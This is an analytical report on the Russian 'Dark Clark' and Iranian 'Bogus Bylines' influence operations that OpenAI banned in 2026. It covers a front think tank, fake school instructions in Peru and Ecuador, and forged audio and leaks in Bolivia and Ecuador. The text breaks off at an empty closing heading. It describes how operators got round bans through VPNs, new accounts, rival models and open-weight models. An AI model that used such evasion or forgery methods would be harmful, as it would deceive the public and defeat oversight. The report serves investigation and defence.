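# Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines: the Russian and Iranian influence operations OpenAI reported in October 2026

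## Covert influence operations and OpenAI's report of October 2026

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, announced that it had banned two groups of accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran, for supporting covert influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes and names both operations.

The operators of Dark Clark appeared to be based in Russia and targeted countries across Latin America. They mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there, though some of their activity targeted domestic politics in Argentina and Bolivia. According to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026), they probably controlled the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank with an invented leader named Mia Clark, and they also spread fake audio recordings.

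The operators of Bogus Bylines, the Iranian operation, wrote under the names of seven fictitious journalists. They used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to pitch them to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles, published between July 2025 and October 2026 in roughly a dozen online outlets (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

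OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines a covert influence operation as a deceptive attempt to manipulate public opinion or political outcomes while hiding who is behind it or what they intend. The company has used nearly the same wording since *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024). The definition requires concealment, but the content need not be false. In June 2026, for example, OpenAI described operators in China who posted links to genuine news stories about American electricity prices. They deceived readers by posing as ordinary Americans in the comments beside the links. An embassy that argues its government's case under its own name falls outside the definition, even if its argument is misleading.

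A false front is an apparently independent organisation or journalist that the operators secretly control. The people who work for one may be sincere and unaware of who controls it. OpenAI believes, for example, that the Social Research Center's employees in Latin America did not know they were working for a Russian group. The tactic predates ChatGPT. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI drew a comparison with a Russian operation in 2020 that posed as an independent news outlet.

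Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence operations for OpenAI, told reporters in May 2024 that AI lets operators produce more text and translate it better, but does not solve their main problem, distribution. Michigan Public (2024) quoted him as saying that they still have to "land it in front of people in a way that seems credible." This gives operators a practical reason to invent institutes and writers. A new social media account has no readers, but a research institute with staff, or a freelance writer with a list of published articles, can reach an established outlet's readers if an editor believes they are genuine.

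### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI can see the prompts people type on its own service, the outputs they receive and the files they upload, along with account and connection data such as the network address from which they log in. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), the June report on operators in China, describes users who wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for comments in English. They requested code to automate logins on several social media platforms and uploaded a document about setting up accounts that would evade the platforms' detection systems. From this material, OpenAI judged that they probably belonged to a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients.

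Once a text leaves ChatGPT, OpenAI is in much the same position as any outside researcher. It can search public pages for the wording, and in the June case it found posts on X that contained text and images from its models. It cannot read the operators' email, so if they draft a pitch to an editor in ChatGPT, it sees the editor's reply only if they paste it in. It also cannot see what the operators wrote by hand or with another company's model.

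Some of the links OpenAI draws rest wholly on public behaviour. The June report covers a set of X accounts that falsely claimed someone had compromised their ChatGPT data. None appeared to have posted text written by OpenAI's models. OpenAI tied them to a group of banned users because they kept amplifying that group's posts, and because accounts from both sets quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. This is reasonable evidence of coordination, but weaker than finding the text of a post in a user's ChatGPT history.

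The chain of command is harder to establish. In one of the June cases, the operators used vocabulary typical of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not determine which institution they belonged to. In October, OpenAI likewise named no Russian government body or intelligence agency as responsible for Dark Clark. It thought Bogus Bylines looked like the work of a commercial contractor, but could not identify which one. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian accounts mostly used ChatGPT to write internal status reports for a superior whose identity OpenAI does not know. So for much of Dark Clark, OpenAI had the operators' descriptions of their actions and had to look elsewhere for signs that those actions took place.

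Both groups reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks (VPNs). A VPN routes a user's traffic through another server, often in another country, so the website receives that server's address instead of the user's. The Russian operators needed one because OpenAI does not allow access to its models from Russia. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Iran either. Many ordinary people in both countries also use VPNs to get around such restrictions, so using one is poor evidence of bad intent.

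A VPN also makes a user's network address a poor guide to their location, so other clues matter more. Antoniuk reports that the Dark Clark accounts mainly wrote their prompts in Russian and the Bogus Bylines accounts in Persian. Language alone cannot prove where a user is, since millions of people speak Russian outside Russia and Persian outside Iran. Two other companies supplied firmer evidence for one of the Iranian operation's personas (invented people with names and biographies). Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) describes screenshots from OpenAI in which Instagram placed the persona's account in Iran, while X showed a connection through an Android app for West Asia.

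### What a ban stops

Some banned operators return to ChatGPT by opening new accounts. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) has a chapter on "recidivist" activity by STORM-2035, an Iranian operation that came back after an earlier ban. Other operators move to a competitor's models. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, exposed an operation with links to an actor that OpenAI had disrupted in 2024 and called A2Z. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) uses the case to show how easily operators switch between models.

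An operator can also avoid AI companies' services altogether by using an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run on their own machines. No company can then read the operator's prompts or close their account. OpenAI noted in its June 2026 report that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasises Chinese open-weight models, and said it could not tell why the operators it had caught used an American model.

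ChatGPT's refusals are a separate, earlier check, though an uneven one. The operators in the June case apparently had no difficulty getting their comments about data centres and electricity bills, but the model refused when they asked for personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident.

A ban also doesn't remove what operators have already published. Posts by one Iranian persona were still up in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site, when NPR reported on the case. Middle East Monitor, a British outlet that had run articles by several of the personas, took down their author pages itself. Social media platforms likewise decide whether to remove accounts, and in the June case X appeared to have suspended a number of them independently of OpenAI's findings.

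The ban took away a tool that Dark Clark used to write reports and make some of its forgeries. The Social Research Center's employees produced much of its published material through their own research, so the center could probably carry on without ChatGPT. Exposure may hurt such an operation more than losing the accounts, because a false front works only while people believe it is independent. OpenAI published the names both operations had invented and shared information with the relevant authorities. The drawback of closing an account is that OpenAI can no longer see what its user does next.

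### The IO Breakout Scale

OpenAI uses the IO (influence operation) Breakout Scale to describe how far an operation has spread. Nimmo devised it before he joined the company, when he was director of investigations at Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks. Brookings, an American research institute, published it in 2020. Nimmo writes in *The Breakout Scale* that even the people who run an influence operation struggle to measure its effect, and that outside researchers usually lack reliable information about what it was meant to achieve. He therefore based the scale on things that anyone can observe from the moment a post appears. It records how many platforms the material reaches and whether it moves from one community of users into others. The higher categories depend on who picks up the material beyond social media.

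| Category | Test |
|---|---|
| One | The material stays in one community on one platform |
| Two | It spreads in one community across several platforms, or across several communities on one platform |
| Three | It spreads across several social media platforms and reaches several communities |
| Four | It breaks out of social media, and mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | High-profile people, such as celebrities or political candidates, amplify it |
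| Six | It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence |

OpenAI put the false claims about ChatGPT data in Category One, for example, because it found the posts only on X and saw no sign that they had broken out. The operation would have moved to Category Four if a national newspaper had repeated the claims as fact, to Category Five if a well-known politician had repeated them, and to Category Six if a ministry had restricted ChatGPT in response.

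As the example suggests, one event can raise an operation several categories at once, whatever the size of its previous audience. A call for violence is enough for Category Six even if hardly anyone reads it. The scale mostly records spread, although Johnson presents the October ratings as measures of severity. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* makes clear that analysts can apply it without measuring any change in the behaviour of the people an operation targets. An operation can therefore receive a high rating without having changed anyone's mind.

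The scale can also underrate an operation. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* accepts that the scale suits operations that need to go viral but finds it less adequate for others. An operator who wanted to reach only a few dozen officials could succeed completely and still rate near the bottom. The objection has some force for false fronts, since a research group may be useful to its controllers for its contacts as well as its publications.

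### OpenAI's reports since 2024

OpenAI began publishing reports on the misuse of its models in February 2024 and published its first report devoted to covert influence operations that May. It covered five operations, none rated above Category Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. Later reports also covered other kinds of misuse. The June 2025 report included hacking, scams and deceptive job applications by IT workers, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) opened its case studies with romance scams. In June 2025 OpenAI's researchers described Chinese propagandists who used ChatGPT to write performance reviews of their own work for their bosses, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). In August 2026, six weeks before the October announcement,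 OpenAI reported banning accounts from Russia that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. By October OpenAI said it had exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. That figure includes only operations that used its models and that it caught and made public, so it does not show how many exist. Across those 30, Bot Mutiny reports, OpenAI found that operations which placed material in real media outlets tended to reach further than those relying on fake social media accounts. Few of the earlier operations had rated above Category Two, but OpenAI put Dark Clark in Category Five and the Bogus Bylines articles in Category Four.

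## The Social Research Center, a research group run from Russia

The Social Research Center described itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with countries in the region, Antoniuk reports. It published research, interviewed experts and kept social media profiles, according to *Rusia e Irán encontraron una manera de colar propaganda en medios reales* (Parolari, 2026). Its stated research topics had no obvious connection to Ukraine, whose reputation the operators mainly wanted to damage.

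Lautman (2026) explains in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that OpenAI named the whole operation after Mia Clark, one of the operators' fake identities, which they appear to have used to run the center. Lautman treats the center as a separate strand from the forged emails and planted stories that are also called Dark Clark, and does not suggest that the center's staff took part in them.

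The Social Research Center had real staff, and only its leader and its independence were fake. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) nonetheless calls the organisation itself fake.

### How the operators ran the center

The operators recruited people in Latin America to do research and, according to Lautman, hired them under the name Mia Clark. Neither Lautman nor Antoniuk says how many people the operators hired, how they found them or which countries the employees lived in.

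Lautman also reports that the operators paid the researchers' salaries under the same name. The salaries made the center more expensive than a website full of generated text. Bank transfers normally identify the sender, so payments from a Russian account would have revealed the employer. The operators presumably paid through an intermediary, though Lautman does not describe the route.

The operators directed the work of the center's staff. Parolari likewise describes control over projects, hiring and pay. The operators could decide what the center studied and what it ignored, which let them shape its output without falsifying the employees' research.

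The articles then appeared on the center's own website, so the Russian operators, unlike the Iranian ones, did not have to persuade an outside editor to accept them. But a new research group's website has few readers. OpenAI's Category Five rating applies to Dark Clark as a whole, so it does not show how many people read the center's articles.

OpenAI was cautious in judging that the operators controlled the center. Bot Mutiny reports that the operators described the center in their status reports. OpenAI warned that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so they may have claimed somebody else's research group as their own.

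That seems unlikely. An operator can read about a public event in a newspaper and claim to have caused it, but hiring decisions and salaries are rarely public, so a group that could supply those details probably had some role in running the center. An email from Mia Clark in an employee's inbox would be stronger evidence, because it would not depend on what the operators told their superior.

### What the employees knew

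OpenAI said the available evidence suggested that the employees "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation" and did their research in good faith. Lautman repeats this conclusion without the qualification.

The evidence is stronger on what the operators hid than on what the employees believed. The Mia Clark persona is a sign of concealment, since the operators would have had much less use for an invented employer if the staff had known the real one. But any private doubts an employee had about who was paying would have left no trace in the operators' ChatGPT accounts. It is reasonable to believe that the employees in general were unaware of the Russian connection, though some of them may have suspected something.

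Antoniuk, Lautman, Parolari and Bot Mutiny all drew on OpenAI's report, so their agreement on this point does not independently confirm it. Former employees could do so, for example by publishing their contracts or their messages from Mia Clark. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* argues that AI companies should routinely report on influence operations, partly because such reports give journalists and academics leads to investigate. The center is well suited to such an investigation because its staff and the experts it interviewed are real people reporters could approach.

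### The articles and the use of ChatGPT

OpenAI found more than 60 articles that the center had published. Many contained original research, according to Lautman, whereas the International Burke Institute published copied work and credited articles to researchers who did not write them.

OpenAI judged that the employees produced much of this material themselves, but Antoniuk does not describe the rest, some of which could have come from another company's model. Lautman goes further than OpenAI's reported findings, calling the employees' work legitimate and saying the center appears to be a functioning research organisation. Her description fits what OpenAI found about how the center operated, but it is not an assessment of the articles' accuracy, and original research can still be poor.

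The best-documented use of ChatGPT in connection with the center was for status reports about it. Bot Mutiny reports that, in most cases, OpenAI did not see these users create campaign material with its models.

Operators may also have used ChatGPT for the center in two other ways. Lautman mentions translation and editing, and Parolari mentions preparing posts, though both are describing Dark Clark in general. Translation would have helped operators who wrote their prompts in Russian and managed staff in Latin America, but neither writer connects it to Mia Clark's correspondence or to a particular article. Antoniuk's opening summary could suggest that ChatGPT helped set up the center, but the uses she then describes are forging documents and scripting audio recordings.

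### What the center could have been for

Antoniuk reports OpenAI's general explanation that both the Russian and the Iranian operators used seemingly independent organisations to spread their messages. This explanation fits the Iranian operation, whose invented journalists wrote about the conflict that interested the operators, more easily than it fits the Social Research Center, which employed people to study the Indian diaspora. Antoniuk and Lautman give no example of an article from the center that attacked Ukraine or took sides in Argentine or Bolivian politics.

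BlackSeaNews' *OpenAI виявила російську кампанію штучного інтелекту, спрямовану на школи*, a November 2026 article on a Ukrainian news site, gives a more definite answer. It describes the center as a way to conceal and expand the operation, with local employees who produced content suited to local needs. This account deserves little weight because BlackSeaNews took the story from another outlet, which had taken it from a third. The article also states as fact that the organisation Politology ran Dark Clark, a question OpenAI left open.

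The operators may have been building a reputation to use later, though this is inference. After publishing dozens of sound articles on trade or migration, the center could publish a misleading one about Ukraine, and journalists who had come to trust the center might quote it. This would explain why the operators paid for original research when ChatGPT could have filled the website for far less money. However, no reported article shows them using the center's reputation this way.

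The center may also have been valuable for the people it could reach. Researchers routinely ask academics and officials for interviews, and the center did interview experts. The operators could have used those conversations to learn who held influence and who might be sympathetic to Russia. They could also have asked their own employees about local politics, and the employees would have had little reason to find the questions odd. Parolari's account shows that the interviews took place, but not that the operators exploited them.

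The articles may have served Russian interests directly. Russia, India and Brazil are founding members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and a Russian sponsor might welcome closer relations between India and Latin America, so the center's work could have been useful without mentioning Ukraine. Research on Indian migrants would also have been a convenient cover, because few readers would look for a Russian campaign behind it.

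The operators may simply have wanted something to report to their superiors, since sixty articles and a payroll are easier to show than a change in public opinion. Their habit of exaggerating their successes makes this motive plausible, and it is compatible with any of the other purposes. Mia Clark's instructions to the staff would be the best evidence for deciding among these explanations, particularly if the assignments shifted towards Ukraine or elections over time.

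## Fake school instructions in Peru and Ecuador and the reaction in Poland

The operators had to build up the Social Research Center, which nobody had heard of. In Peru, by their own account, they used the authority of a real institution instead, posing as education officials and sending instructions to schools. Someone did the same in Ecuador a few weeks later. Most of the evidence for Peru is what the operators told their superior, although OpenAI confirmed the press coverage that followed. For Ecuador, the evidence includes coverage by Ecuadorian journalists from June 2026, almost four months before OpenAI published its report.

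### The emails to schools in Peru

The operators claimed that in May 2026 they wrote to schools from an email address that seemed to belong to the Regional Directorate of Education in Lima, Peru's capital. According to Bot Mutiny, they told the schools to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist leader of the 1930s and 1940s.

BlackSeaNews gives more detail, though at third hand. It dates the instructions to May 21 and describes 10- to 15-minute events honouring three Ukrainian political figures, as part of a "National Day of Cultural and Linguistic Diversity" that it says was invented. The United Nations marks a World Day for Cultural Diversity on May 21, so a head teacher who checked the calendar would have found a real day similar to the one in the email.

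The fake instructions asked schools for only a quarter of an hour. Few Peruvian teachers would have had reason to recognise Bandera's name, which is also the Spanish word for "flag". An event about Ukraine would not have seemed outlandish either. La Razón's *Embajada de Ucrania lleva actividad cultural y educativa a colegio* (2026) describes a genuine visit in June 2026, when the Ukrainian embassy took a cultural and educational activity to a school in San Borja, a district of Lima. Nothing connects that visit to the hoax.

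According to Lautman, the operators also told their superior that some schools had followed the instructions and sent back photographs. The operators' claim is the only evidence of this. Lautman does not say how many schools took part or whether OpenAI saw any of the photographs.

If the photographs exist, the operators could have used them to show a superior that the emails had worked and to illustrate a news story. A journalist who examined them would have found real pupils at a real event. To discover that the sender of the instructions was fake, the journalist would have had to ask the education directorate whether it had written to the schools.

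### The stories in the press

The operators next claimed to have placed stories about the events in Peruvian and Polish media. This claim is better supported, because OpenAI found matching articles in both countries' press. Lautman describes the stories as accusing Ukraine of spreading extremist ideology in Latin America.

The existence of the articles does not show how the story reached newsrooms. The operators may have pitched it, but a reporter could have heard about an event from a parent or seen pictures that a school had posted. If the operators sent the emails, they were responsible for the story in either case. They may instead have taken credit for someone else's hoax, but OpenAI evidently did not think so, since it calls the episode a "Russian fake".

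Neither Bot Mutiny nor Lautman names the newspapers or gives the dates of the articles, so it is unclear whether the Polish outlets took the story from Peruvian ones. Doing so would have been natural, since an editor in Warsaw can't easily telephone a school in Lima, and a local newspaper's article would have looked like adequate support.

### Why Bandera's name divides Poles and Ukrainians

Bandera grew up in Galicia, a region that had a large Ukrainian population and came under Polish rule after the First World War. He joined the Organisation of Ukrainian Nationalists (OUN), which wanted an independent Ukrainian state and assassinated Polish officials. A Polish court sentenced him to death for his part in the 1934 killing of Poland's interior minister, Bronisław Pieracki, but the sentence was commuted to life imprisonment. He left prison when Germany invaded Poland in 1939. The OUN split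 the following year, and he led its more radical wing.

In June 1941, days after Germany attacked the Soviet Union, his followers proclaimed a Ukrainian state in Lviv. They hoped for German support, but Germany did not want an independent Ukraine and arrested him. He spent most of the next three years in German custody, part of that time in the Sachsenhausen concentration camp.

While he was there, his wing of the OUN set up and led the Ukrainian Insurgent Army, usually known by its Ukrainian initials, UPA. In 1943 and 1944 its units massacred Polish civilians in Volhynia and eastern Galicia, now in western Ukraine, to drive the Polish population out. Estimates of the dead range from about 50,000 to more than 100,000. Polish forces killed Ukrainian civilians in reprisal, though far fewer.

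Many Poles associate Bandera above all with these massacres, which Poland's parliament declared a genocide in 2016, while many Ukrainians honour him as a symbol of the struggle for independence. The UPA went on fighting Soviet rule into the 1950s, and a Soviet agent murdered Bandera in Munich in 1959. His defenders point out that he was in German custody during the massacres and that historians have found no order from him to carry them out. His critics reply that the killers belonged to his movement and acted on its programme of a Ukraine without Poles. They also point to OUN members' part in violence against Jews in 1941.

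Lautman writes that Moscow has invoked Bandera for decades to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. Bandera was an obvious choice for a Russian operator who wanted to turn Poles against Ukraine, and Poland was a valuable target because it is one of Ukraine's most important supporters in the war.

The story from Peru fitted what Polish readers already believed about how Ukrainians regard Bandera. Ukrainian towns have put up monuments to him, and such commemorations continue to cause rows in Poland. In October 2026, for example, city councillors in Lviv declared 2027 the year of the UPA and of Roman Shukhevych, who had commanded it. Niezalezna.pl's *Skandal wokół UPA. Europoseł przypomina, jak głosowało środowisko Tuska w PE* (2026) describes the political uproar that followed. The hoax added the suggestion that Ukraine was now exporting this cult to children on another continent. A Polish reader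 who already resented the monuments would have had little reason to doubt it.

### The member of the European Parliament

Some of the articles included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament (MEP), according to Bot Mutiny's account of OpenAI's findings. Lautman writes instead that one article prompted the response, which would mean the MEP brought the story to a new audience rather than just answering a reporter's question. NPR attributes the claim about the MEP to the operators' internal reports. These accounts suggest that the operators boasted of a reaction and that OpenAI then found one in print.

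Bot Mutiny and Lautman do not name the politician or quote the response. The politician may have condemned Ukraine or only asked for an explanation, and how far the hoax succeeded depends heavily on which it was.

Several Polish MEPs are candidates because they spoke about Bandera and the UPA during 2026. At the end of June, members from Law and Justice (PiS), a right-wing party, asked the European Parliament to debate and pass a resolution on the UPA's killing of Poles. PCh24.pl's *Europosłowie PiS* (2026) presents the request as a response to the Ukrainian authorities' glorification of the UPA while Ukraine seeks to join the European Union. wPolityce.pl's *Europosłowie podejmują kroki w PE. "Przypomnieć czym było UPA"* (2026) links it to statements by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Both outlets are on the Polish right and sympathetic to the initiative. The dispute also worried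 people on the other side. In *УПА доходить до Брюсселя*, written for Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, Абрамович asked how a debate in the Parliament could harm Ukraine.

In September another Polish MEP, Marcin Sypniewski, called for an end to financial support for Ukraine and tore up a portrait of Bandera. He held Bandera and Shukhevych responsible for the deaths of more than 100,000 people, most of them unarmed civilians. Vesti, a Russian state news outlet, reported the speech in *В Европарламенте призвали лишить Украину денег из-за героизации бандеровцев* (Попов, 2026), which shows that Russian media readily cover this quarrel without needing forgeries.

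None of the reports ties its politician to the school events, so none of these names should be attached to the reaction in the Peruvian story. Nor should the hoax be credited with the June initiative, for which the Polish outlets give other causes. OpenAI judged that the fake "both fed on, and fed into" the tensions between Ukrainians and Poles. The Polish press amply supports the claim that it fed on them. The evidence that it fed into them consists of the articles themselves and one politician's comment, a modest addition to an argument that was already loud.

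### How Peru and Ukraine responded

BlackSeaNews reports that the fraud came to light only two months after the emails, when the Ukrainian embassy made an official inquiry and Peru's education ministry issued a warning. If that timing is right, the false story went uncorrected until late July, and the embassy visited the school in San Borja before anyone had exposed the fraud. The articles may have alerted the embassy, though BlackSeaNews does not say so.

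The warning is important evidence because it would show, independently of anything the operators wrote, that the fake emails existed. But Bot Mutiny and Lautman do not mention it. The ministry's own text, or a copy of one of the emails from a school, would make this part of the case much stronger. Bot Mutiny and Lautman also do not mention a correction by any of the newspapers that ran the story.

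### The loyalty oath in Ecuador

In mid-June 2026, videos spread on Ecuadorian social media showing groups of children repeating an oath after a teacher. Chanatasig Solórzano (2026), in *¿Estudiantes deben jurar lealtad a Daniel Noboa en Ecuador?*, reported that the children were supposedly swearing loyalty to President Daniel Noboa. On the evening of June 16, Education Minister Gilda Alcívar denied that her ministry had ordered or approved any such oath.

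Alcívar said that heads of schools in Quito and Guayaquil, Ecuador's two largest cities, had received messages from a Gmail account. The sender posed as the ministry's Directorate of Continuing Training, provided posters and instructions for organising the oath, and asked schools for photographs to prove that they had complied. El Telégrafo's *Alcívar denuncia una presunta campaña de manipulación política en escuelas* (2026) quotes her as calling the affair an orchestrated act of political manipulation. She also said the ministry had filed a formal complaint. Teleamazonas' *Ministra presenta denuncia por 'manipulación política' de niños en aulas de Ecuador* (2026) reported the complaint the same evening.

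These reports are independent of OpenAI and the operators, but much of their content comes from Alcívar, whose government had an obvious interest in disowning the oath. Chanatasig Solórzano noted that investigators would still have to verify the minister's claim of a political operation.

It is also not certain that any school complied. A photo caption in *Ministra de Educación presenta denuncia en la Fiscalía por manipulación política* (Moreira, 2026) says that the authorities considered the video false, which could mean that someone fabricated the footage or only that the oath it showed had no official standing. BlackSeaNews states flatly that some schools carried out the instructions. Chanatasig Solórzano describes several videos, with groups of children and a teacher, which fits BlackSeaNews's account better. This description also makes the evidence of compliance stronger in Ecuador than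 in Peru, where no comparable footage has surfaced.

According to BlackSeaNews, the oath also named Erik Prince, the founder of the American private military company Blackwater. Noboa had announced an alliance with Prince against organised crime in 2025. An oath to both men would have made the president look like an autocrat in league with a foreign mercenary. The oath had nothing to do with Ukraine, so it belongs with the operators' attempts to influence domestic politics elsewhere in the region. The instructions could cause a scandal even if few schools obeyed, because a single video could reach the whole country and the minister had to repeat the allegation to deny it.

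The evidence linking the emails to Dark Clark is weaker than the evidence for the emails themselves. Lautman lists Ecuador among the countries that OpenAI found the operation had targeted, but only BlackSeaNews attributes the oath to Dark Clark. The similar methods in Peru and Ecuador support that attribution. In both countries the sender posed as a branch of the education authorities and gave schools a short ceremony to perform, and the schools sent back photographs or were supposed to. If BlackSeaNews is right that the Peruvian fraud remained hidden until July, an unrelated group in Ecuador could hardly have copied it in June.

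The resemblance would be weaker evidence if it came only from the operators' status reports, because Alcívar made the details of the emails public on June 16. A report written before that date that included the Gmail address or the wording of the oath would be much stronger evidence. So would a match between the accounts OpenAI banned and the Gmail account's login records, which Ecuador's prosecutors could request from Google.

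## Forged letters, audio and video in Argentina, Bolivia and other countries

Dark Clark's operators also made forgeries for the general public. Unlike the fake school instructions, which head teachers had to obey, these only had to circulate to work. Antoniuk reports that the operators had ChatGPT forge supposedly leaked documents and write scripts for fake audio, and that some of these fakes appeared online. According to NPR, OpenAI found that fakes made with AI made up a minority of the operators' work.

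The best-documented forgeries come from Ecuador and Bolivia. In Argentina, the operators claimed credit for a false story about President Javier Milei's dogs and for graffiti attacking him, but the evidence that they were responsible is much weaker.

### The leaked documents

A fake leak is a forged document that someone passes off as an official's private paper. Readers tend to trust what they think an official wanted to hide, and the supposed secrecy explains why nobody can find the original in a public archive. The official can deny writing it, but an official who had written it would deny it too.

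Russian operators forged letters long before ChatGPT existed. Those behind Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that Nimmo investigated while at Graphika, spent years planting forged letters on blogs and forums. One from August 2018 carried the name of Spain's foreign minister, Josep Borrell, and described an invented plot to assassinate the British politician Boris Johnson. Few of the forgeries found an audience, and their clumsy language helped researchers recognise them. ChatGPT could have helped Dark Clark avoid such language, since an operator who wrote prompts in Russian could ask for a letter in a ministry's formal Spanish.

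Less is known about the forged letters than about Dark Clark's other forgeries. Antoniuk does not name the country, the supposed author or the allegation in any of them, so it is unclear whether they were aimed at Ukraine or at local politicians. She says some of the fakes circulated but does not distinguish the letters from the recordings. The recordings did circulate, but the letters may never have.

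### Ecuador: the recruitment video and the consul's voice

Two forgeries in Ecuador were meant to damage Ukraine's reputation. The first was a TikTok video with the false claim that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine against Russia. Lupa Media, an Ecuadorian fact-checking outlet, reported on the video in March 2026, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026).

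The claim was partly based on fact. Ukraine openly recruits foreign volunteers, and many Colombians have gone to fight there. In early 2024, Ecuador had also quarrelled with Russia over the war, after President Noboa proposed giving old Soviet-made weapons to the United States in exchange for new equipment. Russia objected that the weapons would end up in Ukraine and suspended banana imports from several Ecuadorian companies, and Ecuador dropped the plan. An Ecuadorian who remembered the dispute might well have believed that the government was now secretly helping Ukraine. The government's role was false, but the detail about shell companies gave readers a reason why no ministry had any record of it.

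CyberScoop does not describe ChatGPT's part in the video or say that the video impersonated anyone. The operators may have used ChatGPT for the script, but Antoniuk mentions scripts only for audio. CyberScoop lists Lupa Media's article among several fact-checks and denials that "appear to be" responses to Dark Clark's propaganda.

For the second forgery, the operators made and spread fake audio clips in which the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. CyberScoop does not quote the insults, date the clips, say where they first appeared or mention any denial by the consul.

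ChatGPT's known contribution to the audio forgeries was the script. It is unclear from the press accounts whether someone read the words aloud or used software to imitate a particular speaker. A convincing imitation matters more for a consul than for an anonymous speaker, because journalists can compare the clip with genuine interviews. But few Ecuadorians would have known what the consul sounded like, so even a poor imitation might have worked on a messaging app.

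The video attacked Noboa's government as well as Ukraine, because it accused officials of secretly sending Ecuadorians to a foreign war. The forgeries therefore don't divide neatly into those about Ukraine and those about domestic politics.

### Bolivia: the water recording

In May 2026, during protests against Bolivia's government, the operators released a forgery unrelated to Ukraine, a fake recording of a supposed employee of the state water company. The speaker claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water to La Paz, the seat of government. The government denied this, and CyberScoop links to an image of the denial on Facebook.

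Water is a politically sensitive subject in Bolivia. In 2000, protesters in the city of Cochabamba forced the government to cancel a private consortium's contract to run the city's water supply, after the president had declared a state of siege. In 2016, a drought led to weeks of water rationing in parts of La Paz, and the government declared a national emergency. People in La Paz had therefore already experienced something like what the recording described. During a protest, they could also see a threat to the water supply as collective punishment, and more of them might join in.

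Using an unnamed employee as the speaker made the clip harder to disprove. Nobody could compare the voice with a genuine recording, and a worker at the company could plausibly have overheard such a plan. Because the claim was about the near future, a listener could also conclude, if the taps kept running, that the leak had made ministers change their minds. The government was the obvious body to deny the story, but the people most likely to believe the recording were already protesting against the government.

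The denial shows that officials had heard the rumour, but not who started it. Antoniuk's account suggests that OpenAI matched at least some of the fakes to scripts in the banned accounts, though neither she nor CyberScoop describes the comparison for the water recording.

The operators' motive can only be inferred. Russia had good relations with the left-wing governments that ran Bolivia for most of the two decades before 2025. Its state nuclear company, Rosatom, built a research centre in El Alto, next to La Paz, and a Rosatom subsidiary signed a contract to extract lithium. President Rodrigo Paz, who took office in November 2025, has sought closer ties with the United States. A Russian sponsor could therefore have wanted to weaken him, or the operators may just have exploited a crisis that was easy to make worse.

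### Argentina: Milei's dogs and the graffiti

In Argentina, the operators claimed credit for a fabricated story that Milei had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs. Lautman reports the claim but does not say where the story first appeared or how much Milei had supposedly spent.

Argentine readers would already have known about Milei's dogs. He owns several mastiffs cloned from a dead dog named Conan, named some of them after free-market economists and has called them his four-legged children. He took office in December 2023 after promising deep cuts to public spending, and his government cut subsidies and let pensions fall behind inflation. Buying jewellery for his dogs while pensioners struggled would have made him look like a hypocrite. The story also drew on something people already found odd about him, so readers who didn't fully believe it could still share it as a joke.

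In October 2023, a similar false story claimed that Ukraine's first lady, Olena Zelenska, had spent more than $1 million at Cartier in New York, and it came with a forged receipt. The use of Cartier in both stories may suggest that the same people made them, but it is weak evidence. Stories about leaders squandering money on jewels are very old, and anyone could have copied the one about Zelenska.

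The operators also took credit for anti-Milei graffiti in Buenos Aires. Unlike the collars, the graffiti required someone in the city to paint it. If Russians paid for it, the graffiti was deceptive because it made a foreign client's message look like local anger. It was not a forgery in the ordinary sense, since a slogan need not contain a false statement. Lautman does not quote the slogans or describe any role for ChatGPT in the collar story or the graffiti.

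Odessa Journal, an English-language Ukrainian news site, describes graffiti that Russian agents secretly commissioned in Buenos Aires during an earlier campaign, but calls it anti-Ukrainian. The slogans may have been different from the ones Lautman mentions, or they may have been the same, since Milei was a prominent supporter of Ukraine early in his presidency and a slogan against that support would have attacked both him and Ukraine. The agents also hung protest banners at football matches.

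The same campaign spread a false story that Chile had arrested Argentine saboteurs whom Milei had sent to attack a gas pipeline. Unlike the collar story, which could only embarrass Milei at home, this one could have caused trouble between the two governments. Argentine editors admitted publishing the campaign's material without properly checking who wrote it, because they trusted intermediaries who presented themselves as "business groups". The collar story could have reached print the same way, though Odessa Journal does not mention it in its account of the editors.

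### Whether the operators were responsible in Argentina

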